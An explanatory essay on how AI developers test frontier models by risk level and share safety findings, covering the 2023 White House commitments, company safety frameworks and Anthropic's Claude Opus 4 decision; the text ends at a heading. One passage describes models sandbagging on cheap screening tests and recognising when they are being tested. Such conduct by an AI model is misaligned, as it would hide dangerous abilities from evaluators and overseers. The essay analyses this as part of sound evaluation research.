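# How AI companies test their own systems by level of risk and share what they learn with industry, government and academia

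## What it means to test by risk level and to share risk knowledge

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) test their models before release, and the leading ones test hardest where they think a model could do the most damage. They also share some of what they learn with competitors, governments, university researchers and the public. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, found that most of these efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law.

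The practice centres on frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These models write text and software, answer scientific questions and can carry out long computer tasks on their own. The same abilities that help a chemist or a network engineer may also help someone planning a poisoning or a computer break-in. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do before they train it, so they have to test it.

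### Why the developer tests first

Self-testing is testing that a developer designs, runs and judges on its own models. It makes practical sense because the developer has the model first, and for a while nobody else can test it. The developer also knows what data the model was trained on, which safety problems came up during training and how the model scored on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that much of this information never leaves the company. Leading developers also have in-house systems that are more capable than anything they sell. Outsiders cannot build a copy to check the results, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

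But the developer also gains from a reassuring result, because a delay for more tests may hand customers to a less cautious rival. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, calls this a "structural conflict of interest". It describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. It adds that members of a close-knit team may keep their doubts to themselves, a weakness that has little to do with money. Either problem can matter even if nobody lies, because a company can report every score truthfully and still have picked the easier test.

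It would be too quick to conclude that outsiders should do all the testing. Outsiders are free of the conflict, but they often lack the access they would need to find a serious problem, and someone who can only type questions into the public product will miss things that an employee could look up. Brundage and colleagues want auditors who have both independence and deep access to confidential information. (Several of them work for organisations that carry out assessments of this kind, which is worth bearing in mind, though it does not make the diagnosis wrong.)

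### Testing in proportion to risk

Thorough testing takes money, time and scarce experts, so no developer tests every system as hard as it can. A routine product, such as a writing aid built on a modest model, gets basic checks that it works and refuses plainly harmful requests. A model that might help someone make a weapon or hack a network is tested much more heavily. Specialists red-team it, deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and the developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm. The developer also adds stronger safeguards, such as filters against misuse and better protection against theft of the model.

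*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the non-profit through which leading US developers share safety and security information, describes the usual steps its members take to decide how far to test a model. The step that takes the least effort is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, the developer can usually stop there. Otherwise, the developer asks experts what currently prevents a novice from making a biological weapon. If they answer that novices lack laboratory skills, the developer tests whether the model can supply those skills. If no such bottleneck remains, the developer simulates the threat. Novices attempt a stand-in for the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the developer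 measures how much the model raises their rate of success. In practice, developers often run these tests side by side or out of order.

The last kind of test is demanding because small groups give imprecise results. Suppose that 10 of 50 novices succeed unaided and 20 of 50 succeed with the model. The model appears to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 points, so the true effect could be trivial or alarming. Narrowing that range takes more participants and more money.

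Regulators must also decide how much testing they may fairly demand. In the *Science* article *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the European Union's legal principle of proportionality to this question. The article's two lead authors work at the European Commission's AI Office. They read the principle as allowing a regulator to require a test if it yields real information about the risk, no less burdensome test would yield as much, and the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

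Their worked example concerns an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three candidate tests, gives the model the sections of code where the testers have planted a flaw. BountyBench more closely matches security professionals' working conditions, but the tester must set up and run several systems. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. A regulator might ask only for HonestCyberEval unless there were signs of higher risk. Failing this test is strong evidence of limited ability, because a model that cannot find a flaw when pointed to it is very unlikely to find one unaided. Passing is much weaker evidence of high ability because the task is so easy, but it is a reason to move on to BountyBench or CyberGym.

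I find this reasoning sound as far as it goes, but it assumes that the model is trying.

Experimenters have seen models underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A model that sandbagged on a cheap screening test would never be given the expensive tests that might have detected it. The expensive tests are also becoming harder to afford. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that rising computing costs and the pace of development were putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models.

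The tests are often inconclusive. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Many developers now write down in advance the levels of ability, called capability thresholds, that would trigger such safeguards.

### The risk of a use and the risk of a model

"Risk level" has two meanings in this field, and the European Union's AI Act, a law in force since August 2024, contains both.

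The Act classifies most AI systems by their "intended purpose", according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, an official guide to the law. Software that sorts job applications is high-risk, as is a safety component in robot-assisted surgery, while a spam filter carries minimal or no risk. The Commission now says the strict rules will begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

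A frontier model has no single purpose, so this method doesn't work for it. The Act therefore bases the risk of the most advanced general-purpose models on what they could do, whoever uses them: whether they could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, make large cyberattacks possible, or escape human control. It presumes that a model poses such "systemic" risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the Commission can exempt models above that threshold and include models below it. The count is a rough measure of ability. It excludes the computation a model does when it answers, which developers can increase to improve performance.

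The pledges, company policies and joint tests since 2023 mainly concern this general capability and leave out many other risks. For example, a model's passing a test for biological weapons risk is no evidence that a hiring tool built on it treats applicants fairly.

### What there is to share, and what is dangerous to publish

A developer that has tested a model has methods and results that others might want, such as a set of questions that probes for knowledge of virology and the model's scores on it. The developer may also have found flaws, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It may have seen outsiders try to steal or misuse its models, or had incidents in which something actually went wrong. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) made an early case for sharing such knowledge, because other developers can use it to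 revise their own safety policies and accounts of failure show where protective measures fail.

But some of this knowledge is dangerous to share. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help the next person who tries (an information hazard), and even a vague account may draw attention to a route that an attacker had not considered (an attention hazard). Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore sorts the results of biological tests by who should see them. The public should normally get the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations, along with a sample question without hazardous details such as the name of the virus. Trusted researchers, other developers and government agencies may also see full threat scenarios and detailed methods. Only the few parties who can act on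 a model's specific weaknesses should learn about them, at least until the developer has fixed the problem or a set period, perhaps twelve months, has passed.

This scheme is reasonable, but the public may see more detail about models said to lack dangerous abilities than about models that have them. The brief allows researchers to withhold most of the potentially harmful detail and publish little more than an overall risk level when a model has crossed a capability threshold, while some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Readers also can't tell whether a company removed a passage because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

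An outsider who has seen the full version can help with that. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, did so in a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

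### Information sharing and incident reporting

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, and it aims to prevent harm. Incident reporting begins when an event meets a set definition and the company notifies an authority, usually because a law or an order requires it to. For example, a developer shares information when it warns its rivals about a new jailbreak, and it reports an incident when it notifies a regulator, within a fixed period, that its model has broken into another firm's servers. Containing the damage is a separate task, called incident response, and a duty to report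 does not give anyone the means to do it.

Near-misses fall between the two. The Frontier Model Forum would leave them mostly to voluntary channels, and it warns that companies will share less if a frank conversation with their peers can trigger a legal duty to report. This is plausible, but it is also what one would expect from a body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under this arrangement, an authority may never hear of an early warning. The Forum's own channel, which rests on an agreement its members signed in March 2025, is for sharing only, and the Forum told a US government standards workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

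### Who does the testing

Besides the developers, two government bodies test frontier models for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and examine the models' safeguards. They are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Private third-party evaluators tend to specialise. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, lists SecureBio as testing for biological risks, Pattern Labs for hacking, Apollo Research for deceptive behaviour, and METR for sabotage and the ability to automate AI research. According to a Frontier Model Forum report on third-party assessments, few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and the lack of common technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

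University researchers are usually in an even weaker position. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their access or receiving legal threats. Free computing credits help, but a provider can withdraw them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues argue that independent evaluators need freedom to choose their methods and publish their findings, the practical means to run and repeat their tests, and enough security to continue from year to year.

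### Four questions

Anyone judging a case of testing and sharing can begin by asking who controlled the test and who only took part. Singapore and Britain led a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents. Researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing for it and prepared test data in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran the models.

Sharing also varies in who is told and how soon. A finding shared with five rival companies may improve their defences without informing the public. A report of a flaw is most useful before an attacker finds it, while a careful account of an accident may still be useful a year later.

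An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that the public learned of hacking failures at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have discovered them or required their disclosure. This is somewhat too strong for Europe, where the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to regulators, though they can do so without telling the public. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines.

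## The 2023 White House commitments and how well they were kept

In the United States, leading AI companies promised to test their models and share what they learned, although no federal law then required it. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed a slightly different text that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

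The eight commitments range from watermarking images to supporting cancer research, and three of them directly concern testing and sharing. The White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies meant them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

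### What the companies promised to test

The companies committed to internal and external red-teaming of major new models, with help from independent experts. They promised to give "significant attention" to five kinds of risk: whether a model made it easier to develop or acquire biological, chemical or radiological weapons; whether it could help find and exploit software flaws; what it could do with tools, including control of physical systems; whether it could copy itself; and whether it produced biased or discriminatory results.

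The text does not specify how long the tests should last, so a company could have tested a model for an afternoon and claimed to have kept its word. It also does not define a failing result or oblige a company to hold back a model that does badly. The wording on timing is inconsistent. In the White House fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces in a public database of AI policies, the companies commit to testing "before their release". The numbered commitment mentions only a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases", though everyone presumably understood that the tests would come first.

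The July commitments also exempted every model then on sale. They applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and that frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The word "current" can be read in two ways. If it means the frontier as of July 2023, the commitments soon covered almost every serious new model. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, a company had to test a new model only if it was the most powerful in the world.

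The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compares a new model with the signer's own best model. That made more sense for a company like Adobe, which was unlikely to release the world's most powerful model. But the new signers had to consider the five risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the text qualifies both testing and sharing by referring to privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. The mention of contracts is awkward because a company negotiates its own contracts and can agree to secrecy in them.

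### What they promised to share

The companies said they would "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. The firmest part of this commitment is a promise to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing common standards and best practices. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new threats but is not required to. The companies also said they would engage with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate".

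The fact sheet is again more definite than the commitment itself. It says the companies committed to sharing information on managing AI risks across the industry and with governments, civil society and academia. The commitment does not set a deadline, name a recipient or identify any test results that the companies must share, so it gave a university laboratory no assurance of hearing about a new jailbreak. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum that same month, but its members did not agree on how to share sensitive information until 2025.

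The promise to report to the public is clearer. For each significant new release within scope, companies promised to publish their safety evaluations, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose, and the text names no one other than the company to decide which findings those are. The companies also promised to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses, for example through "bug bounty" programmes.

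### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of whether companies kept the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a study for the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

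The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each commitment varied just as widely:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of content | 4 | 92% |
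| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for third-party reporting | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The top score, for watermarking, overstates how well companies did, because those that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. Weight security, in the bottom row, ranks last on either of its two figures, which differ because the study gives Palantir zero in the text and full marks in the table of scores.

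The companies did poorly on testing, which was central to the pledges. Seven of the 16 had published evidence of internal red-teaming, and eight had published evidence of external red-teaming. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had covered all the listed risks. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them, but only five reported safety evaluations.

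Small differences between companies probably mean little. The two people who scored each item initially agreed on 75.6% of items, and the full group settled the rest. Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. Some judgements also look doubtful. Amazon received no point for external red-teaming because the scorers found no relevant evidence, yet they noted under another indicator that Amazon reported using it. And because every indicator counts equally, watermarking contributes more to a company's total than red-teaming does. These problems couldn't explain a gap as wide as the one between OpenAI and Apple.

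Wang and colleagues also found that early signers and members of the Frontier Model Forum, which were largely the same companies, scored higher. Six of the seven July signers belonged to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, well below the average for the September group. Forum members averaged 74.4%, and the other signers averaged 40.7%. Membership counted as evidence on two indicators, but this could account for at most 7 points of the 34-point gap. A more likely explanation for most of the gap is that the members were large developers whose usual practices already resembled the commitments.

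### What public evidence misses

The study's main limitation is that it could score only what companies disclosed. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to tell the public how they met their commitments. A zero therefore means that the scorers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have done the work. This matters most for the security of model weights, where disclosing too much could help a thief.

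Relying on companies' own documents can also make a company look better than it is. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a news article from the pledges' first anniversary, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the Post. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks, and gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming. That may be the right score under their rules, but a point is weak evidence of how good a test was.

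Bug bounties raise the same problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks. Stein-Perlman also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested for self-replication, which the commitments name. Meta replied that it did assess its models for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor to self-replication.

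Private sharing is even harder to judge. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Nine got the point for sharing with other companies, and for Forum members the evidence was their membership. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with government, based on publicly announced agreements that gave the Institute access to their models.

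So a company could earn the point by joining the Forum without ever sending a warning, while one that called officials every week about new threats would earn nothing if it kept the calls confidential. The 53% average for information sharing mostly counts memberships and announced agreements, and doesn't measure whether useful warnings reached anyone in time.

Meta claimed credit for sharing because it had publicly released material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues did not count this material because they were looking for information that was not already public, though Meta still got the point for sharing with other companies as a Forum member. Leaving out public releases seems right, since the most useful warnings are often unsafe to publish. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance and require a public progress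 report, perhaps six months after signing. For private sharing, such a report could state how many warnings a company had sent, to what kinds of recipient and after what delay, without revealing their contents.

### The attempt to make reporting a duty

The federal government could briefly require companies to provide some of this information. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful models (Federal Register, 2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

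Companies would have to report their training plans, who held a model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming. The order listed tests for help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. Until the Commerce Department defined other criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

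Section 4.2 made only part of the pledges mandatory. It required companies to report their test results, but did not itself require them to run any tests. The results went only to the government, so rival developers and university researchers did not benefit directly.

Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024 and proposed a permanent system that September. The proposal, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would require companies to notify the department every quarter of any training run above the threshold that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. The department would then send detailed questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. Commerce promised to keep the answers confidential.

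The burden would have been light. The Commerce Department estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on reports. With 15 companies, that is roughly 330 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time.

The survey also complicates the finding that only two companies shared information with government. In 2024, Commerce demanded and received confidential answers from AI developers, very likely including other companies that had signed the commitments. If so, officials already held information from those companies that no public scorecard could count.

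President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. AGORA lists the proposed rule, which had rested on that order, as never finalised. Nobody had withdrawn the voluntary commitments, so they remained in place after the duty that the Biden administration had built on them ended. The White House again chose a voluntary approach in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes that year's order as expanding national security oversight of advanced models without requiring licences or advance clearance.

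### Whether the pledges changed anything

Supporters can point to the pledges' speed. The administration got seven leading developers to agree to one text without waiting for Congress, then added nine more companies. Several people told Transformer that the commitments let policymakers see possible rules in action before writing them into law. The executive order built on the commitments, and its list of tests closely resembles theirs.

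Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, said in September 2024 that companies had kept their promise to publish test results with major new systems, as Miller reported in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (2024). Six of the seven original signers gave Miller details of what they had done, and all seven said they tested their systems internally and externally.

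But it is difficult to show that they did these things because of the pledges. MIT Technology Review found more red-teaming and watermarking after one year, but according to the Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed. Wang and colleagues can't settle this either, because they have no earlier scores for comparison and their automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first pledge. A company could have earned points for something it was already doing.

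The objection that the pledges restated existing practice fits the largest developers better than the September signers. The largest developers had commercial reasons to test their products and describe them, and the wording left them free to decide how much to do. The September signers averaged only 44.6% after more than 15 months, so either they were not doing some of what they had pledged or they saw little reason to document it. Either way, the pledges had not led the companies to follow a common standard.

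Critics also doubted that companies would keep such promises under competition. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, told a Senate committee that the commitments were positive steps but "not enough". Harris (2024) recalled that Facebook had voluntarily reduced the number of viral videos in 2018, and that TikTok then took the business Facebook had given up. Companies can also revise their own rules when the market changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes how developers that once broadly prohibited military work had come to pursue it. The White House commitments did not include a ban on military work, but they also carried no penalty for companies that changed course.

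## How company safety frameworks tie tests to risk levels

The White House commitments did not define a failing test result. Companies try to do so in safety frameworks, which they write for themselves. A framework names the severe harms that worry the company, sets a capability threshold for each, and ties that threshold to tests, safeguards and release decisions. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later described the policy's central principle as "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became good enough at biology to help someone make a weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

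### Anthropic's policy, step by step

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version Anthropic listed on 2 December. It covers four threats: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and AI that speeds up research to a dangerous degree. The policy sets no separate threshold for hacking, although Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

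Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the capability threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage, and use it. The policy does not put a number on "significantly".

The policy does not fix the tests in advance either. Its first version relied on prespecified evaluations, but Anthropic dropped them in October 2024. It argued that a predefined test might miss a new risk, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Staff now gather whatever evidence they think is relevant to the threat and base their argument on it, and the company must publish the evaluations, the results and the reasoning.

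The margin for error has also become less exact. In 2023 Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still well short of being dangerous, with a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computation used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. A buffer makes sense because models keep improving between rounds of tests, but nobody knew how to design a test that reliably gave this much warning. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several answers, and one round finished three days late. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of the capability that further progress would add,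 and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six.

A model that reaches the threshold for known weapons must have protections at least as strong as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The core protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' questions and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. In the design Anthropic sketched in 2024, a small model would also scan conversations afterwards and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. Staff would then patch any jailbreak they found. Vetted users, such as safety testers, could get exemptions. ASL-3 also includes security measures to stop thieves from copying the model's weights.

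Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the danger.

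Anthropic publishes its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. The company can remove sensitive passages from the public version, but it must disclose the removals and give the full text to at least 200 employees. The argument about sabotage in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, consists of eight numbered claims. The first is that the models probably do not have strong hidden abilities. The report also includes a review of this argument by Claude, the company's model.

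Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and its redactions would prevent readers from judging the company's conclusions.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its most informative test was an uplift trial, a simulated threat with a control group. According to the system card, a technical document Anthropic published with the Claude 4 models, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet. Other participants could also use Claude Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

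The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The Opus 4 group's average was therefore about 2.5 times the control group's. Anthropic had estimated from a rough model of the threat that a ratio of five or more would mean significant additional risk, while a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

Opus 4's factor of 2.5 was below the threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. One reason is that the two numbers are close and the measurement was imprecise. Anthropic reported margins of plus or minus 13 percentage points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If those margins describe the uncertainty in the averages, the true factor could have been as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38), which would be reassuring, or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12), which is well above the threshold.

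The trial also measured only part of the threat. Someone who writes a good plan may lack the practical skill to carry it out in a laboratory, so the result could overstate the danger. But it could also understate it, because participants had only two days and a determined attacker could spend months with the model.

Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to apply the stricter standard unless it could show that a model was far enough from the threshold, even if there was no proof that the model had crossed it. Anthropic had shown this for earlier models but could not for Opus 4. The rule is sensible because the two possible mistakes have such different consequences. Unnecessary filters take effort to build and inconvenience some biologists, but the company can relax them later, whereas missing filters could contribute to an epidemic. Anthropic still kept Sonnet 4 on the lower standard.

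However, on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal a model. It explained that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal a model in any case. This explanation is plausible, but no outsider had to agree to the change before Anthropic launched the model.

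The level of risk remains uncertain despite better tests. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company now describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests are too weak to show that it is high.

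### What became of the promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a promise to stop if safeguards were not ready. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The 2025 version, in force when Opus 4 came out, publicly committed Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

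This promise was never absolute. Earlier versions of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger. The company could also rewrite the policy at any time, and did so on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

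The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are much more demanding, and the company states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A firm duty to delay survives in only two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
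- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** If there is strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument for their own highly capable models, Anthropic will delay until its protections are at least as good.

Neither case covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing in that situation, although that is probably when the public would most want a company to stop.

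In its defence, Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make matters worse, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It adds that one company may be unable to provide the safeguards that more dangerous models would need. RAND, a research institute, has concluded that its highest security standard for model weights, designed to withstand the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it argues that this would have been worse than admitting the problem.

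A promise that nobody can keep offers little protection, and the essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company with openly abandoning its commitments rather than breaking them in secret. But it objects that Anthropic has replaced hard barriers with arguments that only Anthropic has to find reasonable. A promise to pause is also most useful when competition makes it hard to keep, but that is when the new policy mostly releases the company from it. By its own account, Anthropic made the change before the race it feared had arrived.

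Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Chief executive Dario Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and describes the company's measures as voluntary first steps towards rules that should bind everyone. A company can evidently hold back without having promised to, but it can also end voluntary measures whenever it likes.

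### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks, with different tiers and lists of risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When OpenAI updated the framework, it explained that "High" ability could amplify existing routes to such harm, while "Critical" ability could open up new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risk without further safeguards. Google DeepMind added an earlier tier, Tracked Capability Levels, in an April 2026 update to its account of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025).

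| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves AI | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; harmful manipulation; AI research; misaligned AI |
| What triggers tests | A new frontier model, or a major change in its abilities or use. Automated tests come first, with closer study by experts where needed | Regular "early warning" tests, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level |
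| Lower tier | High: security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release | Tracked: assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk |
| Upper tier | Critical: safeguards during development as well as before release | Critical: a detailed safety review before release, and stronger security |
| If rivals do less | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the danger | The February 2025 version warned that Google DeepMind's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones |

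OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's risk tiers do not match exactly. High is the lower of OpenAI's tiers, but a model that reaches it needs safeguards before it can go on sale. That makes High closer to Google DeepMind's critical level than to its tracked level. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, the tracked level applies when a risk has become significant but has not reached the critical level. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

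The frameworks also cover different risks. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025 and left it to other policies, while Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to its framework. Self-replication was one of the five risks OpenAI had promised the White House it would examine, but OpenAI put it in a research category, where it is still working out threat models and tests. A company may keep testing for a risk after moving it, but the result no longer triggers a set response.

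OpenAI's top tier, Critical, is also unfinished. According to the analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 text did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. That omission became pressing on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. The classification was soon disputed.

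### How the Seoul commitments spread the idea

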